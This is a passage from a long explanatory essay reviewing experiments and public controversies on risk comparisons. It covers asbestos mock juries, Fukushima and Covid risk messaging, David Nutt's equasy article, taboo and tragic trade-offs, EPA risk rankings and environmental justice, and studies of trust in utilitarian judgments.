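People were much less tolerant of comparisons when they discussed them in a group. Johnson also ran two focus groups, with 22 people in total. Without being prompted, participants said they didn't want industrial risks compared with smoking or driving. They asked for "apple-to-apple" comparisons, such as tap water with bottled water. They were uneasy or hostile when a business or government used a comparison to explain its own activities, because they felt they had no control over its decisions. But they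 welcomed comparisons that would help them make their own decisions, such as what to do about drinking water or radon.

It's unclear how to reconcile the focus groups with the questionnaires. People may dislike comparisons in general but still find a particular well-written one useful. Or they may react worse to a comparison when they hear it in a group than when they read it alone. Johnson mentioned the second possibility but had only a little anecdotal evidence for it.

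Participants responded particularly well to promises to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk, whatever they thought of the comparisons. They cared more about what the company was doing to protect them than about how large the risk was.

### The asbestos trial

Slovic, Kraus and Covello tested whether a statement changes people's minds, which ratings of it don't show. They had 117 people, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, play jurors in an invented court case. The jurors had to decide whether a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school had exposed pupils and staff to an unreasonable risk. All of them learned that pupils who spent three years there faced an extra lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million.

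One group gave its verdict on that basis. A second group also saw a table of larger risks, in deaths per million people. These ranged from 88,000 for smoking a pack a day for twenty years to 4 for living in a brick house, and included 170 for a daily diet drink containing saccharin and 11 for eating peanut butter every day. An expert for the company, "Dr Davis", explained the table and professed no concern about anyone attending the school, including family. A third group saw all of this and then read a reply from an expert for the school, "Dr Stewart".

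| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure and the comparison | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the comparison and the criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

Jurors who saw the comparison unchallenged were more lenient, although by the manual's standards it should have gone badly. It came from a witness for the accused company, compared an involuntary risk to children with smoking and diet drinks, and included the peanut butter. The groups were small (30% of the second group is eight people), so the percentages are rough, but nothing in them suggests that the comparison backfired. When the first group saw the table after answering, 21 of the 30 jurors lowered their risk rating, nobody raised it, and only two switched from guilty to not guilty. Slovic and colleagues didn't ask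 the jurors whether they resented Davis.

Stewart's reply cancelled the whole effect. Stewart made the points about benefits, alternatives and consent, and added that levels might be much higher than the average reading during repair work. Stewart conceded that the risk might still be very low but didn't want to expose children to it unnecessarily. It makes sense that this changed verdicts, but it's more surprising that the average risk rating went all the way back up, since Stewart had barely disputed the number. Perhaps the point about repair work persuaded jurors that the true risk was higher. Or perhaps jurors who are asked how high a risk is include its unfairness in their answer, which would fit the earlier findings on what laypeople mean by risk. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Stewart made all the points at once.

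Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, repeated the trial with the same materials. The comparison again lowered ratings of risk and guilt, and the criticism again raised them, but both effects were much smaller and changed only a minority of judgments. In another version, Davis raised and dismissed the likely criticisms in advance. Psychologists call this "inoculation" because a weak dose of an argument is supposed to protect people against the full one. It seemed to work, since jurors who had heard Davis's dismissals were less likely to change their minds when they read Stewart's reply.

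This finding is useful, but a speaker can inoculate an audience against a sound objection as easily as against a bad one, and Stewart's objections were mostly sound. A company that says "some people will tell you this risk is involuntary, but that's irrelevant" has protected its comparison from the objection without answering it.

People's prior beliefs mattered far more than anything either expert said. In *Varying Risk Comparison Elements*, Johnson (2004) repeated the trial with 309 people and varied the comparison. Concern about asbestos, together with beliefs such as "any exposure to a carcinogen leads to cancer", explained 33% of the variation in how hazardous people judged the situation to be. Adding people's backgrounds and all the features of the comparison raised this only to 36%. After Johnson allowed for prior beliefs, only one feature of the comparison still made a clear difference.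 People who saw the risks compared on several dimensions, such as injuries and illnesses as well as deaths, reacted more negatively than people who saw only one. So a speaker who compares only deaths is using the version that makes people worry less, even if unintentionally.

At least one comparison has backfired in an experiment. In *The Risks of "Putting the Numbers in Context"*, Freudenburg and Rursch (1994) told people about a proposed hazardous waste incinerator and asked how they would vote on it in a local referendum. A simple statistical summary made people somewhat more willing to vote for the incinerator, while a comparison with the risks of smoking slightly reduced support. The difference between the two messages' effects was statistically significant. A slight loss of support is much milder than outrage, but it is the result one would predict from the manual, and it should worry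 a company more than a poor rating for clarity.

### Angry and frightened readers

Most of these participants had no reason to be upset. Sandman's distinction between hazard and outrage suggests that a comparison might work with calm people but fail with angry ones. In June 1993, researchers tried to make people angry first. They mailed made-up news stories and a questionnaire to homeowners in two towns in North and South Carolina, and 1,402 people returned the questionnaire.

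Each story was about radiation in people's homes. In one, radon from natural uranium gave residents a 40 in 1,000 lifetime chance of lung cancer. In another, the radiation came from concrete foundations made illegally with sand that had covered a nuclear waste store. The lifetime risk was only 1 in 100,000, but the story also cast doubt on the state official in charge. A third story had the same low risk without the scandal. The researchers then added up each person's answers to four questions to get a score between 4 and 23 for how threatened that person felt.

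Among readers who saw only the cancer figure, those given the radon story scored 13.9 and those given the nuclear waste story scored 12.6. The difference wasn't statistically significant, even though the radon was 4,000 times more dangerous. Making the nuclear waste risk ten times smaller lowered the score only slightly, to 12.0. Readers who were told, instead of the cancer figure, that their level was 200 times lower than normal background radiation outdoors scored 10.9. Their average anger was 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 among those who saw only the cancer figure. A chart that showed the risk near the bottom of a ladder, beside stroke, diabetes and bowel cancer, had a similar effect.

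A comparison that makes a risk look small can calm angry people, at least when they are only reading about the risk. It didn't remove the effect of the scandal, because people who saw the chart still scored 10.4 if they had read about nuclear waste and 7.6 if they had read about the same risk without the scandal. Comparisons can also increase concern. Readers who learned that their radon level was 20 times normal background felt more threatened than those who saw only the cancer figure.

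The setting favoured the comparison in two ways. The test results came from an independent university scientist, whom all the stories presented as trustworthy, rather than from the official readers had learned to distrust. The comparison was also between two levels of radiation, which is much less provocative than comparing nuclear waste with peanut butter. Comparing a pollutant with its normal level can still mislead, because some pollutants are harmful at normal levels and others are harmless at many times those levels. But readers trusted the scientist equally with and without the comparison.

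The largest test concerned a real disaster, the Fukushima nuclear accident. *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides* (Murakami, Nakatani and Oki, 2016) surveyed 9,249 people in Fukushima, Tokyo and Osaka nearly five years after the accident. Each participant read one of 15 versions of information about radioactive caesium in food. The simplest gave only the current dose, which was so small that a year of eating local food in Fukushima would theoretically shorten a life by 27 seconds. Other versions added comparisons from all five of the manual's ranks, including the legal limit for food (rank 1), natural radiation (rank 3), arsenic in rice and seaweed (rank 4) and smoking (rank 5).

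The smoking comparison, which was ranked at the bottom, did best. Compared with giving the dose alone, it made the odds that people felt they understood the risk about three times as high, while the legal limit made them about twice as high. To test whether people actually understood the risk, the researchers also asked how it compared with the risk of dying in a traffic accident. The right answer was about a thousandth. Only the version that combined the smoking comparison with a figure for the cancer risk from the caesium clearly improved people's chances of getting this right.

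Murakami and colleagues also measured what they called "backlash", and no comparison clearly raised or lowered it among participants as a whole. Between 1.5% and 8.6% of people showed it, depending on where they lived and what they read. Backlash depended much more on who people were than on which version they read. The odds of backlash were about four times as high for Fukushima residents who had evacuated as for people in Osaka. People who trusted the central government had less than half the odds of those who didn't.

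"Backlash" is a misleading name for this measure, though, because it meant giving the information the lowest possible rating for accuracy. People can find a comparison accurate and still be enraged by it, as many of Tyson's readers were. The smoking result therefore shows that people didn't reject the comparison as false, but not whether some of them found it offensive.

The smoking comparison also did not clearly make people more willing to accept the risk. This may be partly because a few lines of text rarely change anyone's mind about radiation. But the result is also what you would expect if people understand that a risk can be small without being acceptable.

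### Covid and vaccine clots

In the summer of 2020, during the pandemic, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues ran four surveys of 5,520 people in Britain, along with interviews, to work out how best to tell people their own chance of dying if they caught Covid. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), they advised giving context by describing a range of other people, with their ages and health conditions, and showing each person's risk from the virus. Listing the chances of other dangers in life was less helpful.

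The following spring, after reports of rare blood clots following the AstraZeneca vaccine, journalists looked for other events with similar odds. In The BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021), Alexandra Freeman argued that this makes little sense, because knowing the chance of winning a lottery doesn't help you decide how to feel about an equal chance of dying. Freeman recommended comparing outcomes that feel about equally bad and are relevant to the decision people face. For the vaccine, that meant comparing the serious clots it might cause with the intensive care admissions it would prevent. Freeman's team at Cambridge drew a graphic showing this comparison for each age group.

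Felgendreff, Siegers and colleagues (2024), in *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19*, tested versions of that graphic in Germany, where confidence in the AstraZeneca vaccine had collapsed. In April 2021, they showed 824 people either the graphic or nothing. Those who saw it rated the vaccine as less risky (3.6 on a seven-point scale, against 4.2) but were no more willing to have it. A second experiment with 1,056 people showed the same pattern. In that experiment, the graphic also had no effect on how likely people thought clots were, so it seems to have changed how the risk felt rather than how probable people believed it was.

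This comparison avoids most of the faults in step 3, because the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit and can refuse. But it leaves out the other vaccines, which mattered to participants. They were much more willing to have a Covid vaccine in general (5.4 out of 7) than AstraZeneca's (3.8), and a preference for other vaccines helped predict who would turn it down. Someone who expects to be offered a different vaccine soon can agree that AstraZeneca's is much safer than catching Covid and still sensibly wait.

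Freeman also wrote that attempts to make people accept a risk by pointing to others of similar size have often, "if not always", failed. Much of the experimental evidence supports this in the sense that comparisons did not change what people were willing to do, except among jurors who heard no reply to the comparison. The evidence that comparisons make people angry is much weaker. Official guidance still tends to stress the danger of giving offence. For example, *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European food safety report from 2021, recommends using comparisons cautiously because they can backfire if people think their concerns are being trivialised.

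### What average ratings miss

Backlash against comparisons that minimise a risk is less general than the field assumed. Sandman has accepted that later research doesn't support everything in the manual, but maintains that its warning about the worst comparisons "holds firm". He could be right about the settings he had in mind. As Johnson pointed out, stories of comparisons backfiring badly tend to come from large public meetings where somebody compared the risk from a factory with the risk of driving to the meeting. The experiments mostly involved people reading alone, and none of them had to face the manager or hear their neighbours react.

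In most of the experiments, the danger was also imaginary and the predicted harm was a small fraction of one death, so there were no real victims for a comparison to insult. The evacuees in the Fukushima survey had suffered real losses, but the comparison they read was about traces of caesium in food, not the homes they had left. None of the researchers read a list of death tolls to people who had just lost a relative, and there are obvious ethical reasons not to.

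These experiments also didn't measure whether readers thought the speaker was treating the people harmed as if they don't count, which matters most for whether a comparison sounds dismissive. The Carolina experiment came closest. Its readers said whether they thought the state official cared about the neighbourhood's health and safety, and their answers were about the same with and without a comparison. But the comparison came with the university scientist's test results, so readers had no reason to hold it against the official.

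An average rating can also hide a small angry minority that would be much more visible after a public statement. Suppose a comparison infuriates 2% of readers and everyone else finds it mildly useful. In an experiment with 300 participants, six people are angry and the average rating is still positive. If a celebrity posts the same comparison to a million followers, 20,000 people are furious and all of them can reply. Other readers then see the comparison alongside the angry replies, and may judge it differently from someone who reads it alone on a form. A positive average in New Jersey and tens of thousands of angry replies to Tyson could both be accurate records of how people react to comparisons.

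## Why putting different victims on one scale can offend

The experiments on factory emissions involved no real victims, but many public comparisons have real victims on both sides. A speaker who calls one group of deaths smaller than another has to put both on the same scale. Some listeners object to doing this, whatever the result, because they feel that nobody should weigh lives at all.

Psychologists have found that people get angry when someone weighs a life against money, but are more willing to let someone weigh one life against another if that person seems to find the choice hard.

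### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Economists often assume that people can trade any valuable thing for any other if the terms are good enough. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, tried to explain why people find some of these trades offensive as well as difficult. For example, parents asked how much money they would take for a child are bothered by the question itself, not by the difficulty of working out an amount.

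Asking for the bill is normal in a restaurant, but asking your mother for it after Thanksgiving dinner treats her as if she were selling you the meal. Fiske and Tetlock argue that people run their relationships on a few different sets of rules. Families mostly share according to need, while shops charge prices. People take most offence when someone applies a shop's rules to something that should be shared according to need, such as the care of a sick child.

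Comparing two things can also undermine one of them, or as Fiske and Tetlock put it, "to compare is to destroy". For example, part of being a friend is refusing to put a price on the friendship, so anyone who names a price shows they aren't much of a friend.

In practice, everybody trades some safety for other things. Few parents spend everything they own on their children's safety, and no government makes its roads as safe as possible. Officials keep quiet about these trades, hand the decisions to obscure committees, or talk vaguely about shared values. Opposition politicians, who don't have to make the decisions, can then expose the trades and call them callous.

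*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of hard choice. A taboo trade-off weighs something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. A tragic trade-off weighs two sacred things against each other, such as one life against another. "Sacred" here means anything a community says it will not trade, whether or not religion is involved. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, which Fiske and Tetlock use as an example, a concentration camp guard forces a mother to choose between her two children. Readers are horrified for her, but they don't think she has put a price on either child.

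### The hospital administrator

Tetlock and colleagues tested the distinction on 228 people, who each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a health care manager at a large hospital. In the tragic versions, Johnny and another desperately ill boy each need a liver transplant, but there is only one liver. In the taboo versions, Johnny's transplant would cost the hospital a million dollars, which Robert could instead spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors.

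In half of the stories, Robert also found the decision easy and made it quickly, while in the other half he found it very difficult and took a long time. He then either saved Johnny or didn't. Participants rated the decision on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined six of these ratings, including how immoral, unfair and disgusting the decision was, into an outrage score.

| Robert's choice | Outrage when he decided quickly and easily | Outrage when he decided slowly and with difficulty |
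|---|---|---|
| A child's life or money (taboo) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's (tragic) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People were angrier at Robert if he took a long time to choose between Johnny and money than if he chose quickly, but less angry if he took a long time to choose between Johnny and another boy. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that hesitating over money makes a person look morally suspect because it implies they might choose the money, while hesitating between two children shows respect for both.

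In the taboo versions, outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert kept the money and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. In the tragic versions, it was nearly the same whichever boy he saved (3.72 for Johnny and 3.81 for the other). People seem to have accepted that one child would die and judged Robert mainly by how he made the decision.

An untroubled choice between two children's lives provoked almost as much outrage as a long deliberation over whether to trade a child's life for money (4.37 and 4.48). So choosing between lives is acceptable only in comparison with trading a life for money, and making the choice briskly can remove most of that difference.

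In the experiment, Robert was always either quick and untroubled or slow and troubled, so the results can't show whether people cared about the time he took or about how he felt. People might not object to a doctor who decided in ten seconds but was visibly distressed. The taboo choice was also less clearly about money than the label suggests, because better equipment and doctors save patients too. Whether a trade-off is taboo can depend on whether people are told what the money is for. If participants had been told that the million dollars would save four other children, the same decision would have looked tragic.

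People may also hold their sacred values less firmly than they claim. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people who said that no economic gain could justify some loss, such as clear-cutting an ancient forest, to think of counterexamples. Doing so had some effect on how absolutely they held the value. But a person who relents after thinking alone might still resent a public speaker who raises the subject.

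### From one liver to two death tolls

A comparison of two death tolls weighs victims against victims, so on this theory it is tragic rather than taboo. Listeners should then object less to the ranking than to a speaker who seems to find it easy. A list of figures would be a poor way to make the comparison, because it doesn't show that the speaker is reluctant to make it. In his tweet, Tyson called the shootings horrific and then went straight to the other causes of death.

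This is an extrapolation, though. Tetlock and colleagues tested how people judge someone who allocates a liver, not someone who says that one risk is smaller than another. The difference matters because Robert had one liver and two dying boys, so he had to choose, and his hesitation made sense. Most people who compare death tolls in public don't have to choose anything. A speaker who agonised aloud, unasked, over whether the victims of a fire or of road accidents were the greater loss would sound grotesque. Reluctance probably helps only when listeners can see why the comparison is necessary.

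People can also be uncomfortable with the choice when they are visibly forced to make it. Fiske and Tetlock describe a simulation in which participants played regulators deciding on a drug against blood clots. In some versions, the drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people, and its side effects would kill 100 or 300 others. Participants who expected to answer publicly for the decision became much keener to delay it for a year or pass it to another agency, even though they knew a safer drug was very unlikely to turn up in that time. Approving the drug would always have saved at least as many people as it killed, and usually far more. These participants seem to have expected blame whichever way they decided.

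An experimenter could test the prediction about risk comparisons by having one group read a brisk ranking of two dangers and another read the same ranking from a speaker who explains why it has to be made and regrets it. Both groups would then say whether they thought the speaker cared about the smaller group of victims. Some related research on Covid doesn't test this. In four American studies with over 4,100 participants, Niemi, Kniffin and Doris (2021), in *It's Not the Flu*, found that people considered Covid a much greater threat than seasonal flu or car accidents, to which commentators had been comparing it. But, like the "backlash" in the Fukushima survey, this shows disagreement rather than offence, and Covid was in fact killing far more Americans than either.

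### Ecstasy and horse riding

In 2009 a British minister accused the psychopharmacologist David Nutt of insulting victims. Nutt chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the government on how harmful drugs are. *Equasy* (Nutt, 2009) described an addiction that had left one of his patients, a woman in her early thirties, with permanent brain damage. According to the text, which the campaign group ENCOD (2009) reposted in full, equasy kills about ten people a year in Britain, causes a serious injury or other adverse event about once in every 350 exposures, and causes over 100 road accidents a year.

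Nutt thought the council would probably want to control equasy, perhaps in class A, which carries the heaviest penalties (at the time, up to seven years in prison for possession and life for supply). He then explained that equasy meant Equine Addiction Syndrome, or the habit of riding horses.

He complained that people argue about drugs without reference to anything else that harms people, which makes drugs look uniquely dangerous. He wanted to know why society tolerates some risky pleasures and imprisons people for others. He wasn't calling for a ban on riding, and he didn't say that ecstasy was safe. He also cited a review of ten years of Scottish newspapers, which had reported one in 250 deaths from paracetamol, one in 50 from diazepam, one in three from amphetamine, and every death associated with ecstasy. The coverage supports his claim that the public had a distorted picture. It also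 helps explain why a politician would think first of the ecstasy victims' families.

Whether riding is more dangerous than taking ecstasy depends on what you count. The Irish Times' *UK expert apologises for ecstasy comments*, a Reuters report, gives both sides' figures. The government said ecstasy killed between 35 and 50 people a year in England and Wales, several times as many as riding. Nutt compared the risk each time. He put acute harm at one in 10,000 for ecstasy and one in 350 for riding, which makes a ride about 29 times as likely to cause acute harm as a dose. But acute harm isn't the same as death, and on the government's death tolls, a ride would be more likely to kill than a dose only if people took ecstasy at least three and a half times as often as they went riding.

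The press also made errors. The Independent reported more than 100 riding deaths a year, ten times Nutt's figure, perhaps by confusing deaths with road accidents. *Ecstasy*, a post on the political blog Lib Dem Voice, gave 10 to 17 deaths a year for ecstasy taken on its own, which is much closer to the toll from riding. So Nutt's claim was defensible for harm per use but wrong for total deaths, at least by the government's count.

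Jacqui Smith, the Home Secretary, didn't dispute the figures when she answered questions in the House of Commons that February. In *The Spectator*, Massie quotes her as saying that most people would not accept the link between riding and illegal drug taking. She said that the article made light of a serious problem, trivialised the dangers of drugs, sent young people the wrong message, and showed "insensitivity to the families of victims of ecstasy". Nutt had apologised to her by then, and she had asked him to apologise to the families as well. A few days later a Commons motion, *Comments Of Professor David Nutt* (Dobbin, 2009), repeated her charges.

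Smith's reaction partly fits the theory of tragic trade-offs. Nutt's article joked about a subject that involved deaths, and "makes light of" is what you would expect listeners to say about someone who ranks deaths without seeming troubled. But Smith also rejected the link between riding and ecstasy. If she had heard Nutt weighing dead riders against dead ecstasy users, the comparison would not have been taboo. She seems to have heard him weighing a respectable hobby against a crime. Consent can't explain the anger either, since most riders and most ecstasy users choose their risk.

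In a BBC blog post, *Equivalence in death*, Mark Easton (2009) turned the charge round by wondering whether anyone would now accuse Smith of trivialising the dangers of riding and showing insensitivity to the families of its victims. This is a good reply. If it's insulting to tell a family that the drug that killed their daughter is less dangerous than riding, it should also be insulting to tell a family whose daughter died riding that riding is too innocent to compare with drugs. The reply doesn't clear Nutt completely, though, since both remarks could be insulting, and a joke about falling off horses could hurt a rider's family too.

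Scientists mostly defended Nutt's right to publish. *Home Secretary slammed for ecstasy 'meddling'* (Corbyn, 2009) reports that Colin Blakemore, a former head of the Medical Research Council, called Smith's demand a challenge to academic freedom. The head of Nutt's university answered that Smith had been commenting on Nutt's public role, not his academic one. Fox, the director of a press office for science, objected in the post *using a sledgehammer to crack a Nutt* that Smith had made Nutt apologise for something he believed to be true after thirty years of research. Fox added that Nutt had not sought the publicity. Reporters from the *Daily Telegraph* had found the article and contacted him just before his council was due to publish its advice on ecstasy.

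These are good reasons for Smith not to have demanded an apology, but a bereaved parent could still have had reason to be hurt. However, Nutt wrote the article for pharmacologists, in a journal where the families would probably never have seen it.

The row reflected a disagreement about what a drug's legal class is for. The council recommended moving ecstasy down from class A after a year's work and a search of more than 4,000 papers. According to a *Guardian* report that Lib Dem Voice quotes, Smith refused, and a junior minister said the government would not signal to young people that it took ecstasy less seriously. Nutt, who treated the class as a measurement, told the BBC that the only correct signal is one based on the evidence. But if the class is a public statement of how seriously the country takes these deaths, saying that ecstasy belongs in a lower one does sound like saying the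 deaths matter less.

Nutt kept his post until the end of October 2009, when the next Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him. Johnson said that Nutt could not advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time. This was a different reason from the earlier objection to Nutt, though people often confuse the two events. The dismissal followed Nutt's *Estimating drug harms* (2009), which argues that alcohol and tobacco do more harm than several illegal drugs, including cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. A Commons committee asked Johnson for the background, and UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009) announced the publication of his response.

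### Whose suffering people will overlook

Easton's question suggests that people notice an insult to some victims much more readily than to others. Maja Graso, Fan Xuan Chen and Tania Reynolds (2021) found something similar in experiments on the human costs of Covid policy. In principle, weighing those harmed by a disease against those harmed by efforts to control it is a tragic trade-off, with lives and health at stake on both sides.

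According to the University of Illinois' *Efforts to combat COVID-19 perceived as morally right*, American participants in one experiment read about a police officer who abused his powers, either to enforce Covid restrictions or to stop speeding. In both stories, the officer cited and detained the same number of people to prevent the same number of deaths. Participants wanted to punish him significantly more when he was trying to stop speeding. In other experiments, participants judged scientists who had made mistakes or had argued for or against protective measures. They found the same harms, such as illness, death and public shaming, more acceptable when these came from efforts to control Covid than from challenges to those efforts.

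In New Zealand, where the government was trying to eliminate the virus, participants read one of two research proposals. One was to study whether controlling Covid might cause more suffering than leaving it alone, and the other was to study whether leaving it alone might cause more. Participants favoured the second proposal. The University of Otago's *Study highlights ‘moralisation’ of COVID response and restrictions* reports that they reacted badly even when someone merely questioned the restrictions.

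Part of this has an innocent explanation. Someone who already has good reason to believe that controlling Covid saves lives may sensibly think the first proposal is less likely to find anything, even if its methods are just as good. This explains the police officer case less well, because the number of deaths prevented was the same in both stories.

Politics also made a large difference. Very conservative Americans were less outraged than liberals by arguments against restrictions, but more outraged when a scientist challenged a state's decision to keep businesses open. Each side was quicker to condemn the scientist who questioned the policy it preferred, so the outrage can't be explained simply by people protecting the victims of a disease and overlooking the victims of a policy. This complicates the theory of tragic trade-offs, in which both sides of the scale are equally sacred. If listeners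 already regard protecting one group as a moral cause, a speaker who mentions the other group may seem to be attacking that cause, however solemn the speaker is.

### Turning different harms into one number

These listeners resist what sociologists call commensuration. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define it as turning different qualities into a common metric, such as a price or an exam grade. Commensuration makes unlike things easy to compare by discarding most of what is distinctive about them, a simplification people often want.

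For some people, refusing this treatment is part of who they are. One of Espeland's cases is the Orme Dam, a project in Arizona that would have flooded most of the reservation of the Fort McDowell Yavapai, a small Native American community. The planners wanted a fair decision, so they tried to put what the Yavapai would lose on the same scale as everything else the dam would affect, such as the water supply and protection from floods. The Yavapai said that their land was not for sale at any price. To the planners, a thing had to be on the scale to count. To the Yavapai, putting the land on the scale already conceded that enough of something else could make up for losing it. (The government eventually dropped the dam.)

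The same difficulty arises for harms that don't kill, such as the wrongful arrests that a count of expected deaths leaves out. An analyst can include them only by deciding how many are as bad as one death. If the analyst chooses 500, then 499 people who spent the night in a cell for nothing count for less than one death. Many of them would find that insulting, and a different number wouldn't help much. But leaving the arrests out is worse. People can reasonably object both to being left out and to how much they count when they are included.

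One way to avoid this is to report different harms separately. Nutt and his colleagues had earlier scored drugs from 0 to 3 on nine kinds of harm, covering damage to the user, dependence and damage to society, and combined the scores into a single ranking. The nine scores are more informative than the ranking because they let readers who care more about crime than about overdoses rank the drugs for themselves.

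Reporting each harm separately also makes it harder to overlook one. *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of National Academies advice to American agencies, describes an accident in Brazil in which two scrap-metal collectors opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and 50 needed treatment. Those figures alone would leave out the clean-up, which cost $20 million, and the losses across the state, where the wholesale value of farm produce fell by half.

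Counting lives on one scale also has some moral merit, because it gives a stranger the same weight as a neighbour, and a victim no newspaper has mentioned the same weight as a famous one. The paracetamol deaths that the Scottish press ignored would count in full. People who feel that counting the dead demeans them are often thinking of the victims they already know about.

### Ranking environmental problems

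For *Unfinished Business*, a 1987 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), about 75 of the agency's managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to property, rather than combining everything into one number. They deliberately left out whether people had consented to a risk and whether it fell on them fairly.

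They concluded that the agency's priorities followed public concern more closely than their own estimates of risk. Radon ranked above hazardous waste sites but got far less attention, the mismatch Sandman had tried to explain. In 1990 the agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reviewed this work in *Reducing Risk* and urged the agency to put its effort where it could reduce risk the most. This advice avoids Cohen and Lee's mistake of treating a ranking of risks by size as an order of priorities.

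*Worst Things First?* (1994), a collection edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding, brought together supporters and critics of these rankings. One critic, the sociologist Robert Bullard, had documented how often American waste sites end up in Black neighbourhoods. He and other environmental justice advocates objected that national totals and averages hide who bears the harm.

Suppose one pollutant adds a one in a million risk of death for 200 million people, and another adds a one in 1,000 risk for 20,000 people who live around a cluster of factories. The first causes 200 expected deaths and the second causes 20, so the first ranks higher. But each person near the factories faces 1,000 times as much added risk as someone exposed to the first pollutant. If the people near the factories are also poorer than everyone else and had no say over the factories, ranking their risk lower repeats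 the unfairness they were complaining about.

The National Academies describe a similar case in Chester, Pennsylvania, a declining industrial city of about 40,000 people, mostly low-income African Americans. Chester already had two oil refineries, a rubbish incinerator and several toxic waste sites. When a company proposed a plant for decontaminating soil, the state offered to assess how much extra risk the plant would add. Community representatives replied that it was unfair to add anything to a city that already had more than its share. They wanted officials to measure something other than the plant's added risk. The EPA's regional office then agreed to assess all of Chester's pollution together, which could show how a new hazard would affect people whose health might already be damaged.

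Other critics objected to any ranking, because it implies that the problems at the bottom must wait. Mary O'Brien, a contributor to the collection, wanted agencies to address environmental problems instead of ranking them. The National Academies cite her complaint that risk analysts ask "Which environmental problems can we ignore?" when they should ask how people can avoid exposure to hazards. Asking her question would sometimes lead to better decisions, since an analyst who only assesses a pollutant's risk may never notice that a factory could easily stop using it.

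Defenders of ranking replied that agencies already rank problems whenever they set a budget, because a million dollars spent on one clean-up can't be spent on another. The National Academies, which are sympathetic to many of the critics' arguments, make a similar point about a mayor who has to choose between reducing chemicals in the water and reducing traffic accidents or violent crime. Without an open ranking, the money may go to whoever lobbies best, which is unlikely to be a poor city like Chester.

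This is a strong reply to O'Brien, but it doesn't cover clean-ups that are paid for outside a shared budget. Under the federal clean-up programme, the company that polluted a site often has to pay, and if it didn't, the money wouldn't go to radon. A company's duty to clean up its own pollution doesn't depend on how the risk ranks. The reply also doesn't answer Bullard's objection, because an agency can accept that it must rank risks and still rank them in a way that hides who gets hurt. That objection needs a different remedy, such as showing the risk to the worst-affected group beside the national total, or bringing the people affected into the ranking.

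Even with better figures, an official and a resident can see different kinds of trade-off in the same decision. The official sees a tragic trade-off between the health of two communities, while a resident of the community that has to wait sees a taboo one between their children's health and the cost of a clean-up. The official can narrow that gap by saying who the money will protect instead, but if the money then goes on something else, the resident was right that their children's health was being weighed against money.

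## What a comparison suggests about the speaker

An official who ranks one neighbourhood's pollution below another hazard may promise that the money will protect somebody else. Residents can't check that promise yet, so they have to guess what sort of person is making it, and the ranking is one of their clues. A resident might reason like this:

1. This person ranks victims by how many there are.
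2. Someone who does that will give up on any group that is small enough.
3. One day I could be in a small group, or my child could.
4. So I can't rely on this person.

Step 2 is the weak one, because a nurse who treats the most urgent patients first doesn't abandon the others, and people who rank dangers for a living can be devoted friends. The worry still has some basis, since most of us want at least a few people in our lives who would help without first working out whether their time could do more good elsewhere.

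People can also accept a calculation and still think less of the person who made it. Scientific American's *Why We Love Moral Rigidity* describes a 2013 paper about throwing a dying man overboard to keep a life raft afloat. Even people who said this was the moral thing to do thought someone who did it lacked empathy and integrity. If risk comparisons work the same way, a speaker can lose an audience's trust even when the audience accepts the numbers.

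### Five studies of trust

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested whether people trust someone less for being willing to sacrifice one life to save several. They mostly used versions of the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read that one person approved of pushing because "it is better to save five lives rather than one", while another refused because killing is just wrong. Psychologists call the first answer utilitarian because it is based on the total outcome, and the second deontological because it is based on duties and rules.

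Participants then played a trust game. They received a small sum and chose how much of it to send to the other person. The experimenters would multiply the amount sent, and the other person could return some of it or keep it all. Sending money therefore meant trusting the other person to share.

| Dilemma | Participants | Share of money sent to someone who rejected the killing | Share sent to someone who accepted it |
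|---|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger (imaginary money) | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Push the stranger (real money) | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Drop the stranger through a trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch the trolley to a track with one worker on it | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Kill a trapped soldier who begs not to be left to torturers | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The trapdoor result shows that participants weren't just reacting to the violence of a push. When the trolley only had to change tracks, the difference was too small to be statistically clear. Everett and colleagues think this is because the worker on the other track dies as a side effect, whereas the plan on the footbridge uses the stranger's body to stop the trolley. In the soldier's case, participants sent more money to the person who accepted the killing, apparently because that choice respected the soldier's wishes. So participants distrusted people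 who were willing to use someone, not everyone who weighed up consequences.

The researchers' explanation is close to the resident's reasoning. Someone who thinks stealing is always wrong seems less likely to steal from you than someone who thinks it depends on the consequences. They also cite a mathematical model in which people can benefit from cooperating "without looking", meaning without first checking what they would have to give up. A friend who always checks first may turn up just as often, but you can't be as sure that they will.

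### Whether reluctance earns trust

In the hospital administrator experiment, people were less angry at an administrator who agonised over which of two boys to save. In a similar test, Everett and colleagues told 292 people that someone had found the footbridge judgment either very easy or very difficult. Participants thought that a person who approved of pushing was more moral if they had found the judgment difficult. But the difficulty didn't clearly make that person seem more trustworthy or change how much money participants sent.

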